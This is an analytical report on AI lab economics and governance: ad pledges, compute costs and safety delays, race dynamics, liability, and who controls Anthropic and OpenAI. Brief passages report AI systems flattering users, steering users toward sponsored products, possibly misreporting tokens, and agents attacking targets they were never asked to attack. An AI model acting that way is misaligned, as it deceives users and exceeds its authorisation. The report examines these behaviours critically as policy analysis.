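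Anthropic pledged that Claude would remain free of ads, with no sponsored links beside conversations, no influence from advertisers and no product placements that users hadn't asked for. It argued that even ads shown separately from Claude's responses would give it a reason to maximise the time people spend with Claude. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (May 2026) still listed Claude as free of ads. All the revenue Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2026 came from usage charges and subscriptions, not ads.

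The pledge costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, which has far more free users. Anthropic also left room to change it, promising to be open about its reasons if it ever needed to "revisit this approach". The pledge doesn't explicitly rule out commissions on purchases that users ask Claude to make, which could reward Anthropic for steering users toward certain products even without ads.

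Technology companies have changed their minds about advertising before. Deda notes that Altman called ads a "last resort" for OpenAI in May 2024, less than two years before the company announced them. Google's founders once warned that search engines funded by ads would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers", according to the Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots*. Google said in January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to Goldman (2026), in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*. This is weaker than Anthropic's pledge because it covered only Google's plans at the time.

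### Do customers reward reliable products?

Labs also have financial reasons to make their products reliable. Businesses supply most of the revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and a bank won't keep paying for an agent that damages its records. Subscribers can cancel within a month. Reputation matters too. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) cites a survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants in which 27% said they would be less willing to use personalisation if their assistant introduced ads.

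This argument works well where customers can see failures. Programmers notice when code doesn't run, and finance departments notice when bills rise. Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 costs less per task, although token billing alone would reward a higher cost. Competition probably explains much of the reduction.

Competition works less well as a safeguard when the harm is hard to see. GPT-4o's test users liked the flattering version. The drug recommendations at Mount Sinai looked medically reasonable, so a patient or doctor would have had little reason to complain. Competition can even make these problems worse if people choose the chatbot that agrees with them most.

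Business customers may also want something different from what the user needs. A booking site that pays for a model, for example, may want it to sell expensive flights. A lab competing for that site's business has a reason to make its model follow the site's instructions, including ones that are bad for travellers. The wide gap between models in the flight test suggests that the market hasn't yet forced labs to meet a common standard.

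### What could reduce the risk?

Labels help users see which part an advertiser paid for when the ad is separate from the answer, but they don't help much if the ad has changed the answer itself. The ads in the Mount Sinai study had clear labels, but the models mentioned them in only 29.9% of a sample of written answers. Labels can also reduce users' trust in the lab. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which people trusted an AI less when it disclosed advertising for a product they had asked about. A lab therefore has a reason to make its labels easy to overlook, which is an argument for having regulators set their size and wording.

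Keeping advertising data out of training would address the deeper problem. The people who train the model would get no data on clicks, purchases or advertising revenue. The lab would also have to ignore those figures when deciding which version to release. Otherwise it could train 20 versions without advertising data, release the one that earned the most from ads, and end up with much the same model as if it had trained on that data. A similar rule for user retention would be harder to follow, because a sudden fall in use can be the first sign of a fault.

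Outside auditors could check whether ads influence a model's answers by asking it the same questions with and without ads. If answers are independent of each other, about 240 with ads and 240 without would give an auditor an 80% chance of detecting a shift as big as the one at Mount Sinai. Detecting a rise from 35% to 36% with the same probability would take about 36,000 of each. Such a small shift would still matter for a product with more than a billion users, so auditors would need cheap, automated access to the version that people use. They would also need to see the lab's training rewards and release decisions to check for flattery or an emphasis on time spent.

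Consumer law already covers some of these problems. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices. Wu and colleagues argue that a chatbot could violate it by hiding sponsorship or concealing prices to make a sponsored product look better. Misreporting tokens to raise a bill would also be hard to defend. The commission can treat a company's broken public promises as deceptive, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's pledges have some legal weight. But the commission would first have to discover the breach, and flattery is difficult to prosecute when the chatbot hasn't made a false claim.

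New laws could restrict chatbot ads. Ji and colleagues report that Senator Edward Markey questioned seven AI companies about advertising safeguards in 2026 and introduced a bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, that would ban chatbot ads to minors. OpenAI's rules already bar ads to minors, so for ChatGPT the bill would mainly turn a company policy into a legal duty.

A complete ban on ads could hurt people who can't afford a subscription. Ji and colleagues built an economic model of a lab that chooses the quality, price and number of ads for each plan. In the model, ads pay for useful service to people who would otherwise get none, but they also make the middle plans worse, which lets the lab charge more for the plan without ads. In some cases, a moderate limit on ads served consumers better than either a ban or no limit. But the lab in the model has no competitors, so the model doesn't show where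 a regulator should set the limit for ChatGPT, whose users can switch to Claude or Gemini.

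## Do large compute bills push labs to take more risk?

A lab that delays a model to make it safer still has to pay for its chips. Anthropic owes its suppliers $69.8 billion in the twelve months to 30 September 2027, an average of $191 million a day, so $8.0 billion would fall due during a six-week delay. It would owe nearly all of that money without the delay too, so the main cost of waiting is the revenue it gives up. The bills affect the decision to delay mostly when a lab is short of cash.

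### What does a delay cost?

Large compute bills could lead a lab's managers to release a model before their safety teams have finished testing it. The lab may have signed contracts that it can pay for only if its sales grow. New models bring much of that growth, so delaying one would postpone the growth while the bills continue. Meanwhile, rivals could win customers with their own models, and investors could mark down the lab's shares, making it harder to raise money for the next year's bills.

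The continuing bill is the weakest part of this argument. Suppose a lab has $3 billion in cash. It expects $14 billion of revenue next quarter if it releases a new model, or $10 billion if it waits three months. The table shows the cash it would have at the end of the quarter, ignoring other costs.

| Compute bill for the quarter | Cash left if it releases | Cash left if it waits | Cost of waiting |
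| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $8 billion | $9 billion | $5 billion | $4 billion |
| $14 billion | $3 billion | –$1 billion | $4 billion |

Waiting costs $4 billion in both rows, so a lab with plenty of cash should make the same choice whatever the size of its compute bill. But with the larger bill, this lab would run out of money if it waited.

Take-or-pay contracts also prevent a lab from saving money by postponing a training run. The lab still has to pay for the chips it had set aside for the run, whereas it could stop paying if it were able to return them at a day's notice.

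A lab that postpones a training run can still use the computing power for something else, such as serving older models, testing existing ones or safety research. Anthropic spent about $107 million a day on compute in the third quarter of 2026. If a postponed training run would have taken a tenth of that compute, a six-week delay would free about $450 million worth of capacity.

The lost revenue is harder to replace. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter. If all of that growth came from new models, and every future model arrived six weeks late, its revenue at any given time would be about 16% lower, or $2.7 billion a quarter based on its third-quarter revenue. The real loss should be smaller, because Anthropic also finds new customers for the models it already sells, but it could be larger if customers moved to a rival and stayed there.

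Investors don't necessarily punish a delay. Before Anthropic's listing, Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* advised them to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, when it announced that it would start training its next model at least six weeks late, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The announcement may not have caused the rise. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) describes unconfirmed rumours that weekend of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could also have attracted buyers.

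### How debt changes a company's choices

Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) that the shareholders of an indebted company may prefer a gamble to a safer plan that is worth more in total. They keep whatever is left after the debt is repaid if the gamble succeeds, but lenders bear any loss beyond the value of the shares if it fails.

Suppose a lab owes lenders $10 billion. It can test its next model thoroughly, or rush it out with an even chance of success:

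| Plan | Value of the lab | Shareholders get | Lenders get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful | $12 billion | $2 billion | $10 billion |
| Rushed, succeeds | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Rushed, fails | $2 billion | $0 | $2 billion |
| Rushed, average | $11 billion | $5 billion | $6 billion |

The rushed plan is worth $1 billion less on average than the careful plan, but shareholders expect to make $3 billion more from it. If the lab had no debt, shareholders would receive its whole value and prefer the careful plan.

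Debt can also lead owners to reject a good investment, as Stewart Myers explained in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* (1977). Economists call this problem debt overhang. Suppose a lab owes $10 billion but is worth only $6 billion. Protecting its model's weights from theft would cost $1 billion and make the lab worth $3 billion more. But the lab would still be worth less than it owed, so the entire $3 billion would go to lenders, and shareholders would have no reason to provide the $1 billion.

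Neither effect should be strong at Anthropic today. It has raised most of its money by selling shares, and Amazon is unlikely to ask for repayment of its convertible notes. Shareholders who own a very valuable company also have a lot to lose from a disaster.

However, compute commitments resemble debt because Anthropic has to keep paying even if its sales fall. If its revenue stopped growing and its savings ran low towards 2030, its shareholders would find a gamble more attractive. OpenAI could reach that point sooner because it is burning cash. Both theories fit heavily indebted suppliers such as CoreWeave better than they fit the labs, but suppliers don't decide when a model is safe enough to release.

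### What happens in a race?

Labs might also take risks to stay ahead, even if they have no debt. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that the world avoids a disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30% chance of disaster.

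A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 minus a number the researchers call "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the other team can win only by going below 0.5, for an expected payoff of almost 0.5. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is 0.8 × (1 – enmity). At an enmity of 1, that payoff is zero, so the other team cuts its safety to overtake. The leader then has to cut its own safety until the other team would no longer gain by overtaking, which happens when the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. The table shows the resulting chance of disaster.

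| Enmity | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.3 | Lead of 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 40% |

The researchers also found that adding teams can increase the danger, as can giving teams more information about capabilities, including their own.

The model doesn't include compute bills, but they could raise enmity, because a lab that would go bankrupt if it came second has more to fear from a rival's victory than a lab with small bills. Leads also seem short. Amodei wrote that US labs are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

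The percentages are a poor guide to real labs, because the model assumes a single race with one winner, in which safety work only puts a lab at a disadvantage. Real labs release many models, and customers who leave can switch back. Some safety work also makes products more reliable and easier to sell. The model would fit better if the first lab to automate AI research gained a lead that its rivals could never close.

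### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's filing suggests that the company takes that possibility seriously. Mowshowitz reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI that then helps build its own successor, the company's core business plan. In his reading, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Yet in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave the same process as one of his two main reasons for slowing down, and warned that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom".

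The filing discusses a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. Rijo reports that on 2 November Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. That month METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work.

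Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic for not committing to slow down alone. The company agreed to host embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly an employee's access, but wanted the other measures to apply to the whole industry. He also thinks Anthropic's S-1 filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The filing does warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

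*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion. It replaced the commitment with nonbinding goals and regular risk reports, and turned some safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't establish a motive, because a lab with no investors could also conclude that a pause would achieve little if its rivals carried on.

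Anthropic gives a similar reason. In June it called for the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*. But it said a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree, as Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* notes. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* points out the tension between such warnings and the release of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable public model.

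*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that stopping would be undesirable as well as infeasible, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose the benefits of AI. Amodei believes AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. None of these reasons depends on the size of the compute bill, so Anthropic might reject a pause even if its contracts let it stop paying for chips.

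### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic slowed down on its own in November, to a limited extent. It moved the start of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said the delay would give it time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The company is also moving more than 100 technical employees to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who moved in earlier months.

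Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that current models stay on sale, so Anthropic loses no revenue immediately. Anthropic's other steps could cost it more. Parekh reports that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the systems that detect misuse. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic also won't use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety researchers can use it. Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

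People disagree about how much the delay achieves. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Both could be right, because six weeks may be a large part of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, but Anthropic continues its other research in the meantime.

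Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, the full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even over six generations of models, the waits would add up to only twelve weeks.

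The delay is still some evidence that large bills don't make caution impossible. Anthropic announced it when its commitments were near their highest level yet, but less than two weeks after a listing that raised more than $80 billion. We would expect this timing if a lab's cash matters more than the size of its bills. A better test would be whether Anthropic makes a similar choice after a bad year.

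Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances have sometimes forced its decisions.

### What did OpenAI do under pressure?

OpenAI shortened its safety testing before it signed its largest compute contracts. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to assess its newest models, compared with months for GPT-4. People familiar with the work blamed competition. OpenAI's contract with Oracle became public that September. OpenAI was already planning enormous data centres in April, so future bills could have contributed, but competition probably mattered more.

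That same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The rule still links OpenAI's standards to what competitors do, much as the race model predicts.

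OpenAI also delayed a model for safety reasons when Sam Altman postponed the release of its open-weight model in July 2025 to run more tests. The company released it in August. The model was free to download, so the delay cost OpenAI little revenue. There seems to be no public example of OpenAI holding back a major paid model for months at a large known cost. Altman quickly endorsed Amodei's September 2026 call to slow down, according to Parekh, but a lab loses no money by endorsing a slowdown unless it acts on it.

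### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

A better way to measure the cost of a pause would be to look at what happens when a lab stops selling a model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

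Anthropic doesn't appear to have published an estimate of the revenue it lost. Its revenue averaged $127 million a day in the second quarter, or about $2.4 billion over 19 days. If the two models would have supplied a quarter of that, and no customer switched to another Claude model, the withdrawal cost Anthropic about $600 million, or 5% of the quarter's revenue. Anthropic still made an operating profit for the quarter.

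Some losses may have come later, since Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter and customers who tried a rival in June may have stayed there. But Mowshowitz offers other explanations for the slowdown, including unpopular versions of Opus, concerns about data retention with Fable, strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, and a possible seasonal dip. The quarterly totals aren't detailed enough to separate these causes.

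The withdrawal is also weak evidence of what a lab would choose, since the government made the decision. It suggests that a lab can lose its best models for almost three weeks without a financial crisis, at least while it is growing fast and can sell older models. A withdrawal of several months would be much harder to withstand, because businesses would have time to rebuild their software around another lab's models.

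### Can higher revenue make a lab safer?

Revenue can pay for safety work, and a profitable lab can more easily wait. A lab that avoided large compute contracts might have less pressure to grow, but it would also have fewer chips for studying its models and less money to hire researchers. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. It doesn't seem to publish how much of that went to safety, but even 5% would be $485 million.

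Amodei argues that success also gives a lab influence, in what he calls a "race to the top". Many people have joined Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, and he asks them to explain their choice to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do. He thinks this works best for a lab in the lead, though he concedes that leading also speeds up the whole field.

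Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety practices. He considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate, so he thinks this is a poor trade. He also notes that a lab in second place can still set an example, a point Amodei accepts.

Whether revenue helps therefore depends on how much of it a lab spends on safety and whether that work keeps up with its models. Outsiders could judge this better if labs published their annual safety spending, including compute. A growing safety budget wouldn't be enough evidence on its own, since $1 billion of safety research may not make up for $20 billion spent on making models more capable.

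### Who would pay for a catastrophe?

A lab has less reason to prevent a disaster if other people would bear most of the cost. Suppose a safety measure costs $2 billion and reduces the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe from 2% to 1%. On average it prevents $10 billion of harm, so it is worth buying. But a lab with $100 billion of assets can't pay more than that in damages, so the measure saves the lab only $1 billion on average. A lab that cared only about money wouldn't buy it.

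The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem. It resembles the gamble that Jensen and Meckling described, except that the victims of the catastrophe bear the losses instead of lenders. Unlike lenders, they never agreed to the risk and received no interest for it. Because the problem doesn't depend on debt, it also affects a lab funded entirely by shares.

Amodei wants to keep existing liability law alongside new AI rules. Labs would pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, and obeying the AI rules wouldn't automatically protect them. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own because the incentives are misaligned. Another problem is that under fault-based liability, a lab owes nothing if a court decides it took reasonable care, even if its model caused enormous damage.

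Courts could make labs pay more for near misses. Amodei describes a group of OpenAI agents that carried out cyberattacks on targets they hadn't been asked to attack. The attacks caused minimal economic damage, so ordinary compensation would have been small. He fears that a more capable group could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed adding punitive damages, so that a lab pays, while it still has the money, for the catastrophe it risked. Judges would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, which is very difficult.

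The law could also require labs to carry insurance. If an insurer thought a lab had a 1% chance each year of causing a $50 billion loss, it would charge at least $500 million a year. The lab could save about $250 million a year by convincing the insurer that it had halved the risk. That would reward safety every year, not just after an accident. But if the insurer couldn't tell a careful lab from a careless one, it would charge both the same, and insurance might make labs less careful.

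Private insurers could cover only part of a catastrophe. US nuclear operators must buy $500 million of cover for each site, and the industry shares further losses up to a total of about $16 billion. A similar pool for AI would give each lab a reason to watch the others' safety practices. It could also protect labs from larger claims if the law capped their liability, as it does for nuclear operators. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that insurers including WR Berkley and Great American had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some policies.

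### Contracts that make a pause cheaper

A lab could negotiate the right to suspend its compute payments during a safety pause. Suppose it has a five-year contract for $10 billion a year and moves 60 days of payments to the end of the contract. The supplier receives $1.6 billion five years late, which costs it about $500 million at 8% interest, or 1% of the contract's total price. The supplier would lose less if it could rent the chips to someone else during the pause, and it could charge the lab in advance for the right to suspend payments.

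Other terms could help, such as a right to sublet the chips or to settle any shortfall in use at the end of the contract instead of every year. Investment agreements would need similar terms. Some of Google's promised funding depends on Anthropic's revenue, so a pause could reduce both Anthropic's sales and its access to funding. Google and Anthropic could leave the months of a pause out of the revenue calculation. OpenAI and AMD could extend the 2030 deadline for OpenAI to earn its AMD shares.

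Suppliers would want to stop a lab from citing safety to suspend a contract when its real problem was weak sales. A contract could let the lab suspend it only if a government ordered a pause in training or an independent evaluator confirmed the safety reason for one. The lab might also have to stop training its largest models on every supplier's chips, so that it couldn't suspend one contract and keep training them elsewhere. There seem to be no public examples of such a clause in labs' compute contracts, though companies keep many terms confidential.

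These clauses wouldn't stop customers from moving to a rival. Only a pause that covered all the leading labs could do that, and Amodei says some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. He has proposed that governments be able to block training or deployment when a model passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. If every lab had to pause at once, none would fall behind the others, but they would all still owe their suppliers, and few other companies could rent that many chips. The case for pause clauses is therefore strongest if governments may one day order an industry-wide pause.

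## Who controls a lab that its suppliers have paid for?

Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter of Anthropic, but neither can vote on ordinary shareholder matters or choose a director. They still have some influence, because Anthropic runs its models on their chips and part of the money they have promised depends on its sales. At OpenAI, a nonprofit with roughly a quarter of the shares appoints the whole board, so Microsoft has no say in appointments even though it supplies OpenAI and owns about the same share.

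### Four kinds of power

Shareholders with votes can approve a merger, change a lab's basic rules and elect directors. Directors hire the chief executive and can overrule or dismiss that person. A company with neither votes nor directors at the lab may still have contract rights, such as a right to hold back money if the lab misses a revenue target. A supplier that the lab can't quickly replace also has power beyond its contract, because the lab has to worry about whether the supplier will renew it.

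When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, they had full legal authority to do so but not enough power to keep him out. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but OpenAI's models ran on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Employees were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

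The table shows who has each kind of power at Anthropic since its listing.

| | Votes on most matters | Directors chosen | Contract or charter rights | Essential supply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven co-founders | 50.1% | Three | Few | Their own expertise |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Four | Notice of some major decisions | None |
| Owners of ordinary listed shares | 49.9% | None | Few | New capital |
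| Amazon and Google | None | None | Conditions on promised funding | Chips and cloud capacity |

### Who votes at Anthropic

The public can buy Anthropic's Class A shares, which have one vote each but can never add up to more than 49.9% of the votes. The other 50.1% belongs to a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder also has about 240 million Class A shares. Together, the founders' Class A shares make up roughly a tenth of Anthropic, so most of their voting power comes from the Class F share. Anthropic can issue any number of new shares without reducing that share's 50.1%.

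If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A shareholders. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company. Founder control of this kind is common. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is much more unusual. Anthropic set it up in 2023 with five trustees, who own no Anthropic shares and choose their own successors. The Trust holds the only Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The founders' share carries the right to choose the other three.

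Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees agree. Employees have Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters and no claim on profits. Rijo found that employees who join a competitor lose these shares, so nobody working for a rival would have a vote.

Outside investors had more power over the Trust before the listing, at least formally. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the Trust without the trustees' consent. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic hadn't published the details, so nobody outside could tell whether the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus in October 2026. If the founders' 50.1% counts towards that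 majority, outside investors would now struggle to reach it without them.

Anthropic has also planned for the founders' departure. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will serve three-year terms once the founders' special share is gone, with about a third up for election each year. A hostile buyer would then need at least two annual elections to replace most of the board, and the Trust would still be an obstacle.

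### How Amazon can own 14.7% under a 12% cap

Before its listing, Anthropic projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of its shares and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Both hold mainly Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as Class A shares but generally no votes. If Amazon sold its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they would become Class A shares with votes, so the voting restriction depends mainly on who holds the shares.

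Google's figure fits the reported limits. One report gave a cap of 14.99%, and legal documents obtained by the New York Times in 2025 showed that Google could own at most 15% of Anthropic. Google's agreement to buy another $10 billion of shares in November also had an ownership threshold, and any money that would have taken Google past it would have gone into a note instead.

Amazon's figure is harder to explain, because Rijo gives its cap as 12%. The two percentages may be based on different share counts. If a company has issued 100 shares and promised another 22.5 to employees and noteholders, an investor with 14.7 shares owns 14.7% of the issued shares but only 12% of the issued and promised shares combined. Anthropic could also have agreed to a higher cap for the listing. The public descriptions of the deal don't show which explanation is right.

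Amazon's preferred shares and convertible notes were together equivalent to about 3.5 billion ordinary shares at the end of September, or roughly a fifth of Anthropic. The 14.7% figure therefore probably leaves out some of the notes.

### What suppliers can do without votes

The suppliers' publicly known contract rights give them limited influence over when Anthropic releases a model. If a delay caused Anthropic to miss its revenue targets, Google could defer some of the $20 billion it has promised. Anthropic had more than ten times that available after its listing, so a deferral would be a serious threat only after several bad years. Amazon's remaining $15 billion depends on new computing capacity, which a delayed release wouldn't affect.

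Control over supply could matter more. SpaceX has no say in Anthropic's governance, but it may have more power to disrupt Anthropic than any other supplier. It can take its chips back at short notice from early 2027, and it builds competing models. It also probably received about half of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, though its share of Anthropic's capacity was smaller because short-term compute is expensive. Amazon and Google would find it expensive to cut Anthropic off, since they would be breaking contracts worth at least $110 billion each and reducing the value of their own shares.

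Amazon, Google and Microsoft influence labs more slowly. Anthropic wrote that they "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces. A lab in that position might avoid launching a product that competes with a partner's, and outsiders would not hear about it. A lab's best protection is to have several suppliers, as Anthropic does.

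### How OpenAI became a public benefit corporation

When OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their money. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, which also controlled the company.

Investors disliked the caps as OpenAI's value rose, and in December 2024 the company proposed a structure that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states. On 28 October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation with ordinary, uncapped shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. The foundation will get more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over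 15 years.

This was a real concession by the nonprofit. Previously, if OpenAI became valuable enough for investors to reach their caps, the nonprofit would have received all further profit. It now receives about a quarter of each dollar of profit, but doesn't have to wait for investors to reach their caps.

The funding rounds of 2026 have probably diluted the foundation's stake below the 26% that Stokel-Walker still reported in November. If all $122 billion from the round that closed in March was invested at the February valuation, the new investors got 14% of OpenAI. That would reduce the foundation to about 22% and Microsoft to about 23%, before counting any shares either bought in the round. SoftBank expected to own about 13%. Nvidia has less than 4%, and Amazon's first $15 billion bought less than 2%.

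The foundation controls the commercial company, whatever the size of its stake, because it can appoint and remove every director. Microsoft's power comes mostly from contracts, and it has shrunk. In the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing power. In April 2026, its licence to OpenAI's technology, which runs until 2032, became non-exclusive, and OpenAI gained the right to sell its products through any cloud company. OpenAI still owes Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total.

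### What must directors weigh?

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. For Anthropic, that benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, in humanity's long-term interest.

The law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give each. A court will generally accept their decision if they were informed, had no personal conflict of interest, and reached a conclusion that a person of sound judgement could reach. Suppose a safety test gives a worrying but unclear result, and waiting three months would cost $3 billion. A careful board could probably defend either releasing the model or waiting, so the duty protects directors who choose caution but rarely requires them to.

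Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Someone harmed by a model can bring an ordinary claim for damages but can't argue in court that the board weighed the public interest badly. At a private company, shareholders must own at least 2% of the shares to sue, which would have cost about $19 billion at Anthropic's valuation in May 2026. At a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) gives an opening price of $111.50, so about 18,000 shares would be enough. Anthropic's listing therefore made its public duty much easier to enforce, although the shareholders most likely to sue may want more profit.

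Delaware also requires a report to shareholders on the public benefit at least every two years. Anthropic plans to publish one every year and includes comments from the Trust (Anthropic, 2026). A company that writes its own assessment can choose flattering measures, so the trustees' comments would be more useful if they described disagreements with management.

OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety and security questions. As a condition of the 2025 conversion, they may consider only the company's mission when they decide these questions, not shareholders' profits. The two attorneys general can enforce the conditions they negotiated. Elon Musk, an early donor, brought a private lawsuit over OpenAI's turn to profit, but a jury ruled against him in May 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

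### Who could delay a profitable model?

Suppose Anthropic's safety team wants to hold back a finished model that would earn billions of dollars. The team's simplest option is to get the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to agree to a delay. Suppliers and public shareholders couldn't outvote him. Only a majority of the board could order the release, and that majority would have to include at least one director chosen by the Trust.

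If Amodei wanted to release the model, the board could order him to wait. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit rule that such decisions go to the board, so directors might have to ask for a vote themselves. The Trust's four directors could win that vote if they all agreed.

An empty Trust seat could change the result. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described the board in early October, when one of the Trust's four seats was vacant and the chief executive could break ties. If the three Trust directors had voted to delay and the two Amodeis and an investors' representative had voted against, Dario Amodei would have broken the tie. It is unclear whether this rule still applies after the listing, but the Trust can avoid the problem by keeping its seats full.

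The trustees can't veto a release. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions, while *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing denies trustees authority over daily management and strategy. Both descriptions are defensible, because the trustees could replace their four directors with people who would vote to stop the release. But replacing directors could take weeks, and a company can release a model in a day. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes a right to advance notice of certain board actions that materially affect the business, which would help here only if it covered model releases.

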